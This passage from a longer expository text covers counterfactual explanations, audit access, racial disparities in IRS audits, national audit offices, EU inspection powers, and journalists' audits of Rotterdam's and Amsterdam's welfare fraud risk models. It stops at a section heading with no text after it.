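Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. The last two aims need different information. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contestability (getting a past decision revoked) from recourse (changing a future one). Telling people that a decision depended on something they can't change, such as their age, doesn't help them get a better one next time, but it may give them their best ground for contesting the decision they got.

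Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual tells people which of their records to check, when an organisation may hold thousands. But Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and a person who contests a decision has to find those errors themselves. The case of the mistaken address supports Huang and Grote, since a person given only the other explanation would check the wrong record.

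They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. With the small model, three queries would be enough to try each input in turn. The limit matters because, as Barocas and colleagues warn, enough answers reveal the model. A lender would worry about its trade secrets, and a benefits office about teaching fraudsters how to pass. An office might therefore allow queries only about decisions already made, but even those would be informative if the model stayed in use.

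Retraining a model doesn't make an explanation of a past decision false. The office only needs to compute the explanation at the time or keep a copy of the model that scored the person. But retraining can make advice about future decisions wrong.

### From inputs to actions

The person cannot act on either explanation of the welfare flag now, because the late report and the move have already happened. It is reasonable to advise them to report on time from now on, but advice not to move would not help someone whose lease is ending.

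Developers can stop the search from proposing changes to fixed traits or reductions in age. These restrictions make the result better as advice but worse as an explanation. Barocas and colleagues warn that a focus on easily changed inputs can conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and mislead people into thinking they controlled the outcome. An office is safer searching twice, with the restrictions for advice and without them for the explanation.

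Real actions also tend to change several inputs at once. A loan applicant who is advised to earn more, and switches jobs to do so, resets their length of employment, and the lender may refuse them again for that reason. They may not know that length of employment counts. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, someone who improves slowly can move past the favoured range.

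Sometimes very similar people must receive opposite advice. Suppose a model flags anyone who works more than 10 but fewer than 30 hours a week, and people can change their hours by at most 12. Someone working 17 hours can avoid the flag only by working less, and someone working 23 only by working more. Between 18 and 22 hours, either change works. If the advice changed gradually from "work less" to "work more" as hours increased, someone in that range would be told to change nothing and would remain flagged.

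*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves this in general. For any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no method of giving a single explanation can both always point to a reachable improvement and vary smoothly with the inputs. The theorem covers attributions as well as counterfactuals. Linear models avoid this problem when the aim is only to cross a threshold, because there is always one nearest point on the other side. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people the whole set of options. In the example, the office would tell everyone in the middle range that they could work either 10 hours or 30.

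### Advice after retraining

The smallest change usually leaves a person just across the threshold, so a slight change to the model can put them back on the wrong side. To measure how often this happens, Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, for example by resampling the training data, starting from different random weights or changing the network's size. They then checked whether counterfactuals that worked on the original network still worked on the altered ones.

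Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked after the model changed in 67.8% of cases on breast cancer data and 52.1% on credit data. Yet retraining on resampled data, the most disruptive kind of change by this measure, altered just 4.9% of the networks' predictions on average. A developer could reasonably call such an update minor, even though many people who had followed the old advice would find that it no longer worked.

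A guarantee that a counterfactual will survive small changes to a model may not hold when the model is retrained. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that computing exactly how well a counterfactual withstands plausible shifts in a network's weights is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method estimates it by sampling small random shifts. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's test on the breast cancer data, 94% of the method's counterfactuals survived such shifts, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. The guarantee was correct for small random shifts, but retraining rarely changes a network in that way.

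The most dependable method, RobX, moves the advice towards past cases that the model accepts by a comfortable margin. Nearly all of its counterfactuals survived every kind of change. On the credit data, however, they required people to change more than twice as much as those from Wachter and colleagues' method, with an average distance of 0.959 against 0.435. *ElliCE* (2026) proves that, for linear scores, the more model change the best counterfactual has to withstand, the further it lies from the person's current record. For example, if a model flags reports more than 20 days late, "report within 20 days" fails if the cut-off moves to 19, while "report within 10 days" is safer but harder to follow.

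That theorem compares the best possible counterfactuals, which search programs don't always find. On the credit data, Marzari and colleagues' method required smaller changes than the simple search, and its advice survived far more often, in 94.7% of cases. So an office may be able to improve its advice without requiring larger changes from the people who receive it. It would have to test this on its own model, since Kostrzewa and Zięba studied only neural networks with numeric inputs.

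### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König and colleagues describe a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches people something, but a simple tool can generate GitHub activity every day. If many rejected applicants use such a tool, the activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model gives it no weight.

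König and colleagues simulated this by refitting models on data that included people who had followed the advice. In a setting based on real college grades, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. The rate did not fall in any of the settings tested when the advice was restricted to changes that would make applicants better qualified, not just raise their scores. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers deliberately made superficial changes easier than real ones. Their preferred method also requires causal knowledge that few offices have.

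Advice to report on time could fail in the same way. If people followed it but made as many wrong claims as before, a retrained model would stop relying on lateness and might flag the same people for something else.

Wachter and colleagues suggest protecting people who act on advice by either continuing to use the old model for them or promising by contract to honour the counterfactual within a set period. A lender could do this and accept some extra bad loans. A benefits office would be promising not to select someone for a fraud check, which is much harder to justify if it later receives new evidence about the claim. The office could more easily promise that late reports from before the advice won't count against the person again.

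## What auditors can learn from each level of access

Most of the methods described so far require someone to run the model. An auditor with only a description of it can't shuffle an input or search for a counterfactual. Even an auditor who can run the model may not know whether the people it flags did anything wrong. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing the auditors' access and methods.

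| Material | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What did the office want the model to predict? Who tested it, and who is responsible for it? | Does the model in use fit the description? Whom does it flag? |
| Recorded outputs | How often did the model flag each group? | Which inputs produced a difference? Were the flags right? |
| Queries | How does the score change when an input changes? | What happens in rare cases that nobody tries? Do the predictions come true? |
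| Model file | Does the model use an input, and with what weights or cut-offs? | Were the past cases sound? How do staff act on the scores? |
| Training data | Who is in the past cases, who is missing, and what counted as fraud? | How does the finished model treat a given person? |
| Recorded outcomes | How often were the flags right in each group? | What would checks have found among people nobody checked? |

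The rows run roughly from the easiest material to obtain to the hardest, but an auditor who has one may not have those above it. DWP assessed fairness using referrals and their outcomes, without examining the model's workings, and a vendor might hand over a model file but keep the training data.

### Documents and logs

Documents show auditors what an office wanted from a model. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, one way to find out what the developers set a model to optimise is to read its code or a plain-English description of the code.

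Documents can't show whether an agency did what it wrote down. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, obtained contracts for Fraudcaster, a tool that cities and states use to detect fraud. The contracts listed validation tests, but when the Center asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary. Reporters who investigated welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam got much more access, but this is rare.

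An auditor can count the people a model flagged if someone kept a log of its past scores and flags. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects whose developers had already shown some interest in privacy, fairness or explanation. Even these developers didn't log fairness measures or SHAP values. Missing SHAP values matter less than missing inputs, because an auditor can calculate SHAP values later from the model and each claimant's record as it stood when the model scored it.

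### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor who counts flags in a random sample needs enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the model flags a share p of a group, and the auditor wants an estimate that falls within a margin m of p in 95 samples out of 100. The number of cases needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a flag rate of 10% and a margin of one percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or about 3,460 cases. The auditor needs that many from each group. The difference between two groups' flag rates then has a margin of about 1.4 points, because chance affects both estimates. Reducing that to one point takes about 6,900 cases per group.

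Auditors need larger samples when a group is small. If a group makes up 2% of claimants, an auditor sampling at random has to draw about 173,000 claimants to get 3,460 of its members. Measuring how often flags are wrong also takes a larger sample, because only flagged people count. If about half of all flags are wrong, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 flagged people, which at a 10% flag rate means 96,000 people in each group. A small town doesn't have that many claimants, so an auditor there can count everyone and still be unsure whether a gap reflects the model or chance.

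The formula accounts only for random sampling error. Claimants can skip the question about ethnicity on the Universal Credit form. If most do, a larger sample of those who answered won't show how the model treats the rest.

### What queries miss

With query access, an auditor can invent claimants and see how the model scores them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, are easy to repeat and work on any type of model. It also argues that query access carries fewer risks than stronger access.

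Eight queries are enough to recover every score in the small welfare model. But a model with 30 yes/no inputs has over a billion possible combinations, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score of anyone who has both a certain benefit code and a certain postcode, and one person in 100,000 has both. An auditor who scores 3,460 random people has about a 3% chance of including at least one such person. With the model file, the auditor could search the trees for every question about that postcode.

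Casper and colleagues base much of their argument on this weakness. The auditor's choice of queries determines which faults the audit can find, and without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent. Queries also can't separate the parts of a system. If an office's software applies a hand-coded exception after the model produces its score, the auditor sees only the combined result. A query that exposes a fault also gives little guidance on how to repair it.

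"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should have access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access, which includes code, documentation, training data and the owner's own test results. The test results help auditors avoid repeating work, and the training data help them trace a fault to its source.

Much of their evidence about internals comes from large neural networks, including language models. A benefits model with a few dozen inputs has less room for hidden behaviour, and an auditor with unlimited queries can already estimate its Shapley values and plot effect curves. For such a model, the training data and outcomes would probably add more to an audit than the model file would. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls query access the minimum and does not settle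 when auditors need more.

### A racial gap in US tax audits

An office usually records outcomes only for people it chose to check, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A tax authority that rarely checks business owners can't learn from those records how many business owners underpay.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, partly solves this problem by also checking some tax returns at random. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses these random checks to study whom the IRS selects for tax audits. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, the team's access stemmed from an executive order on racial equity that President Biden signed on his first day in office. Treasury economists then worked with Stanford researchers on data from about 148 million returns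 and 780,000 tax audits for 2014.

The IRS doesn't record race or use it as an input when selecting taxpayers for tax audits. Yet Elzayn and colleagues estimate that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, when the overall audit rate was 0.54%.

The team reports a range because it had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods. For the lower figure, it counted each person as partly in each group, in proportion to the estimated probability that they are Black. For the upper figure, it fitted a straight line to audit rates against that probability. The true gap lies between the two if certain correlations have the right sign, which the team checked by matching some of the tax records with self-reported race. This largely answers the worry that using estimated race can hide a gap or create a false one.

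The gap was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The team could find the gap using past audit selections and estimated race, but they needed audit outcomes to explain it. They used the random tax audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS selected the same share of claimants, about 1.45%, by different rules.

| Rule for selecting claimants | Black claimants selected | Other claimants selected |
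|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the rule targets all underpayment instead of overclaimed credits. Black claimants' returns more often claim children who don't qualify (27% against 16%, by one estimate), which inflates their credits. The largest underpayments come mostly from people who hide business income, and these people are disproportionately not Black. A tax authority can't select returns by actual underpayment, because it learns the amount only after an audit, but the rules based on predictions show the same reversal.

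According to public documents, the IRS's main programme for these claimants aims to find people who don't qualify for credits. Few readers would have guessed from that aim that Black claimants would face nearly three times as many tax audits. An auditor who had all the outcomes but didn't know the aim might have blamed the prediction model.

The model may still account for some of the gap. Selecting taxpayers perfectly by overclaimed credits would leave a gap of about 1.1 points, but the actual gap was almost 2. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that uneven prediction errors contribute. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims for children are more likely to lack the father's identity when the taxpayer is Black. This part of the explanation is less certain, because the team had to keep the details of the IRS's selection confidential and relied mainly on simulated models.

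Changing the target would also cost money. Checking a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, so a fixed staff would have to check fewer people. The team estimates that the extra underpayment detected would far exceed the extra cost.

### How national audit offices work

National audit offices examine whether governments spend money and run programmes properly. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint white paper on auditing machine learning. *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's office, Riksrevisjonen, dates the white paper to 2020 and its update to 2023.

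Beckstrom, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, summarises the paper in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. He writes that auditors don't necessarily need specialist knowledge if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. Many of the questions would suit any project, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and can maintain the model after the consultants leave. An auditor with technical skills can try to reproduce the model, check that the developers didn't test it on the cases they trained it on, and train other models for comparison. The comparison could show whether the agency gained anything by choosing a model that is hard to explain.

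The UK's National Audit Office warns in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that developers often focus on a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness and compliance. Its *AI auditing tool* page describes a newer catalogue, which adds Brazil's audit office to the original five and covers changes to models and monitoring in live use.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) rejects the black-box label because its auditors could examine every algorithm they identified. Most were simple, and none was fully self-learning. But when the Court tested three algorithms in more depth, it met obstacles unrelated to the mathematics. For two that outside organisations managed, it couldn't establish whether many of the required security controls were in place. For one, the operator had not kept the data, to comply with privacy law, so the auditors couldn't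 check afterwards whether the algorithm treated people fairly.

The Netherlands Court of Audit then selected nine algorithms in current use, mainly for their effect on the public and their risk. They ranged from simple matching programs to systems that partly automate decisions. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that only three met all the Court's basic requirements. According to the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), those three assess medical fitness to drive, match traffic fines to number plates and check benefit payments.

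Many of the failures concerned management. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity documents couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely, but this doesn't show that the system was biased. To find out, someone would have to compare its forecasts across neighbourhoods with crime data that don't depend on where officers patrol.

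Later work suggests that the problems persist. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, many of them experiments. They had published only 5% in the public register, and for more than half they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. According to the Dutch interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, the Court examines three algorithms in each annual audit. At that pace, examining all 433 systems would take about 144 years.

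The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) recently audited iTrechter, a police system that searches for matches to profiles. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), its June reply to questions from parliament, reports that the police justify the traits in their profiles with objective information. This reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but the police have taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can arise through proxies. They also had not carried out a data-protection impact assessment, and for about half of the profiles examined they had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data. In the same round of audits, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) calls for improvements to an algorithm that Customs uses for export checks.

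### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Model owners object that stronger access could leak trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues recount that Google, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. An owner can provide an interface through which auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the owner's servers. Auditors can also develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real model and data. For unrestricted access, auditors can work in a secure room on the owner's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. The contracts can follow those used in financial auditing,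 with confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

On-site work requires auditors to travel, and nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a thorough audit and fully secure, because an auditor could reconstruct the model from some combinations of answers. For a benefits office, though, claimants' records are usually more sensitive than the model's weights. On-site work suits such records because the auditor can study individual cases and leave with only the totals.

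A harder problem is that owners have little reason to grant access. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* notes that too little access prevents some audits. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives the public unjustified confidence in a system.

### Checking that an explanation came from the deployed model

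Explanations from an interested party can mislead, so auditors need a way to check them. If the office publishes a directly readable model, anyone can recompute a score. If the model is secret, an auditor on the premises can rerun a random sample of logged cases and compare the results with the scores and explanations the office sent out. If all 300 cases in a sample match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the other logged cases have a mismatch.

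Cryptography makes this possible without revealing the model. Before scoring anyone, the office publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the model file. If the office later changes even one weight, the file will no longer match the string. With each explanation, the office then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that the committed model produced the result, without disclosing the weights. For a Shapley value, the commitment must also cover the method and the background population.

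Such a proof takes far more computing than the score, and an attribution may require thousands of scores. It also shows only that the calculation was correct. The claimant's record could still contain a false address, and the model could still discriminate. The proof also can't show that staff acted on the score, unless the office's records link the score to their decision. For most benefits offices, an auditor with a log and a copy of the model would probably be cheaper and would learn more.

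### Powers of inspection in the European Union

In the European Union, national data-protection authorities can order an organisation to provide any information they need for their tasks. They have had this power since 25 May 2018 under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They can also carry out data-protection audits and obtain access to personal data and, subject to procedural law, to premises and equipment. The article doesn't mention models or source code, but its wording is broad enough to cover both when a model processes personal data. The Oxford Internet Institute writes that AI has no equivalent of the financial authorities that can require access to information, which is too strong for the EU.

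Article 74 of the AI Act is more specific. It gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the documentation of high-risk systems and to the data used to train, validate and test them, remotely where appropriate. The authorities can obtain source code only after a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Neither provision mentions the fitted weights, which determine how a learned model treats people, so an authority might have to argue that the weights count as documentation or code.

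Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Act's rules for the high-risk uses in its Annex III, including credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, apply only from 2 December 2027. As European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its October 2026 update, legislators postponed these rules this year, partly because the technical standards were late. Until December 2027, a data-protection authority is much more likely than a market surveillance authority to demand the data behind a benefits model.

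## Two welfare risk models taken apart: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Journalists carried out two of the most detailed audits of European welfare systems, though they had no power to demand the models. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined a gradient-boosted model from Rotterdam and an explainable boosting machine from Amsterdam, which the cities had built to choose whom to investigate. Gradient-boosted models are usually called black boxes, while explainable boosting machines can be read directly. Comparing the two audits comes close to testing how much readability matters, although the cities also gave the auditors different data.

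### Getting hold of Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them by risk score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some had to send in bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the team contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city also shared the list of inputs, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook, and it released the model file when court action became possible.

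The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts of how each input's values were distributed. According to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the file behind the charts contained the records themselves, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The team took legal advice and decided to keep the data until publication. The city later called the disclosure a mistake and asked the team to delete the data.

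The auditors therefore had the code, the model file and the inputs for the people in the training data, but not the labels, which record whether each investigation found a violation.

The model adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so it can contain up to 4,500 questions. Its 315 inputs include age, gender, the length of a person's last relationship, how often they emailed the city, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Reading the model file would teach a person little, though anyone who had the file could run the model.

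### Comparing groups and changing one trait

The auditors ran two tests on every input. The first, statistical parity, compares real groups. For parents, it asks whether

P(flagged | parent) = P(flagged | not a parent)

The second, controlled statistical parity, is the set-everyone test, which scores the same people twice with only one trait changed. It asks whether

P(flagged | parent, other inputs = c) = P(flagged | not a parent, other inputs = c)

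For both tests, the auditors counted the top 10% of scores as flagged, as the city's code did. If 17% of parents are in that top 10%, parents are over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to get a flag | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed 720 days ago |
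| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

For parents, most of the difference disappeared in the second test. Parenthood itself raised scores a little, but other inputs that tend to go with it, such as relationship history, accounted for most of the difference. A developer who deleted the parenthood field would therefore leave most of the over-representation in place.

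For gender, the second test shows a larger effect than the first. In the training data, changing only gender made a flag 1.25 times as likely for women as for men. The model raised women's scores because they were women, but other inputs partly cancelled the increase. The auditors also ran the tests on artificial records that imitated the training data. In those records, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, but changing everyone to a woman clearly raised the scores. Counting flags alone would have missed this penalty for women.

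About 20 inputs concerned language, so testing one at a time understated their effect. When the auditors set all the relevant inputs to indicate poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set them to indicate good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin.

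Age was the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next, according to the city's own evaluation. Changing only age moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

The auditors also tried to avoid creating impossible people. They found more than 130 rules linking the inputs, such as the rule that a parent must have at least one child, and changed linked inputs together. Some odd combinations remained, such as people over 60 with young children.

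### Combinations of traits

Because the auditors could run the model on individual records, they could also test several traits at once. They changed all the people in one copy of the data to migrant mothers, and all those in another copy to single Dutch men. The model flagged people in the first copy more than five times as often. This is an extreme case, because the auditors built the profiles from traits they already knew raised the score.

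An average effect can also differ greatly from the effect on one person. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a report produced with WIRED, follows Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old whom the city investigated in 2021 after the model selected her. Investigators found no wrongdoing. Using a reconstruction of the model, she started with the profile of an average person, which scored 0.3483, and entered her own details one at a time. Having no plan for finding work raised the score to 0.4174, and 20 years at the same address lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside central Rotterdam brought it back above 0.4. Changing the gender to female then raised it to 0.5123, and further details, including her divorce, brought it to 0.643.

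Changing the gender added roughly 0.1 to her score, about five times the average effect. The amount would probably have been different if she had entered her gender first, but she could at least see from the sequence that gender affected her score.

### Fifty-two people under 27

The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations. People under 27 made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have included about 880 of them, but the training data included only 52. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random, an estimate of how many young people break the rules could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. Age, the model's most important input, was therefore least reliable for the people the model rated riskiest. An auditor could not have learned this from the model file, because it returns a score whether the person is 22 or 50.

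Only some of the city's cases came from random checks. Others came from anonymous tips or investigations of a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover violations more often than group investigations do, and tips more often concern women, then a model will rate women as riskier even if they aren't. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The violation label also covered honest mistakes.

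### Why the auditors could not count wrong flags

Without the labels, the auditors could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men. Suppose a model flags 110 of every 1,000 women and 90 of every 1,000 men. If 60 of the flagged women and 40 of the flagged men broke the rules, it wrongly flagged 50 people in each group. If instead 30 of the flagged women and 50 of the flagged men did, it wrongly flagged 80 women and 40 men. The model, the inputs and the flags are identical in both cases, so further queries could not distinguish them.

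The labels would have let the auditors calculate error rates for people the city had already investigated. To estimate error rates for all recipients, the auditors would also have needed to know which investigations the city had chosen at random. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges both gaps and adds that the city retrained the model every year, so earlier versions may have behaved differently. The version it tested, from 2020 and 2021, shared 70% of its inputs with the version from 2017 and 2018.

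The threshold is uncertain too. Scores in the training data were higher than among recipients in general, so the cutoff for the top 10% was also higher. When every record was changed to describe a migrant mother, 26% scored above that cutoff, and nearly 50% scored above an estimate of the real one. The city also investigated only about 3% of recipients through the model each year, not 10%, although the auditors found similar patterns at other thresholds.

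Their one measure of overall accuracy was a figure in the city's documents, according to which the model was 50% better at finding violations than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, checks chosen by the model would find one in about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a chart of the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing". Her description seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right, but more than two in three investigations would still have found nothing.

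van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the list of inputs and the history of Dutch welfare policy were enough to identify the biases before anyone used the model. The list was certainly enough to raise objections to gender and language. It could not have shown how much each counted, or that being single had little effect on the score while the length of a relationship mattered. It also could not have shown that the model flagged Turkish speakers less often than average.

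### Rotterdam's response

Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's audit office, had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some inputs might produce biased results. The city said the model estimated the risk of fraud rather than detecting it, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

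The city accepted the journalists' overall findings. It said its own tests had found similar bias, that four changes to the inputs had not removed the bias, and that no such model could be entirely free of it. It also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. Yet the city confirmed that nobody had used the script in the code that checked whether the model flagged some groups too often. Annemarie de Rotte, who ran the city's income department, said in 2023 that the city was choosing people at random while it worked on a replacement.

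### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications, a job caseworkers had done before. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding something wrong.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine so that people could see what produced each score. The model had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

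The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, opposed it. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

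When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, Amsterdam complied at once. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the auditors' tests itself and returned the totals. These totals, which the Rotterdam audit had lacked, showed right and wrong decisions in three datasets, with applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by gender or citizenship.

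### Four measures of fairness

Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out four ways to compare results across groups. TP is the number of people the model rightly flagged, FP the number it wrongly flagged, and TN the number it rightly passed. The figures are for the first version of the model.

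| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

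Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures and better on the false discovery rate. Both a defender and a critic of the model could therefore have cited accurate evidence. Its flags were more often right for non-Dutch applicants, but among applicants who had made no serious mistake, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged.

Both are possible because the groups had different shares of applications worth investigating. Wrongly flagged applicants were 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. Applicants not worth investigating were therefore 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, of all non-Dutch applicants, and the other 60% were worth investigating. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants.

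In general, if p is the share of a group worth investigating and s is the share flagged, then

false positive rate × (1 − p) = false discovery rate × s

because both sides equal the false positive share. If two groups had the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and share flagged, they would also need the same p, unless the model never flagged anyone wrongly. So when p differs, an imperfect model can't be fair by all these measures at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further and writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The equation doesn't imply that, since a better model could narrow several gaps together. But in Amsterdam, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants was likely to widen the gap in the false discovery rate, because that gap already pointed the other way.

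The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the same proportion of each group would be needlessly investigated. This can still leave the groups with different false positive rates. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, with the same shares worth investigating as before, the false positive rate would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

The value of p also depends on who decides what is worth investigating. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement. If staff were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct were wrong, and the table understates the bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process.

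### Reweighting the past cases

By the city's chosen measure, the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers' errors as well, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

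The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among past cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. A case with twice the weight counts twice when the program adds up its errors, so the program in effect fits the model to records in which nationality and suspicion are less closely linked. An input that predicts suspicion mainly as a proxy for nationality then becomes less useful for prediction.

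On the data from the first trial, the method nearly equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not been trying to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still treat women with a migration background unfairly even if it was fair to migrants overall. The auditors could not test this because the city gave them totals for only one trait at a time.

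### The 2023 pilot

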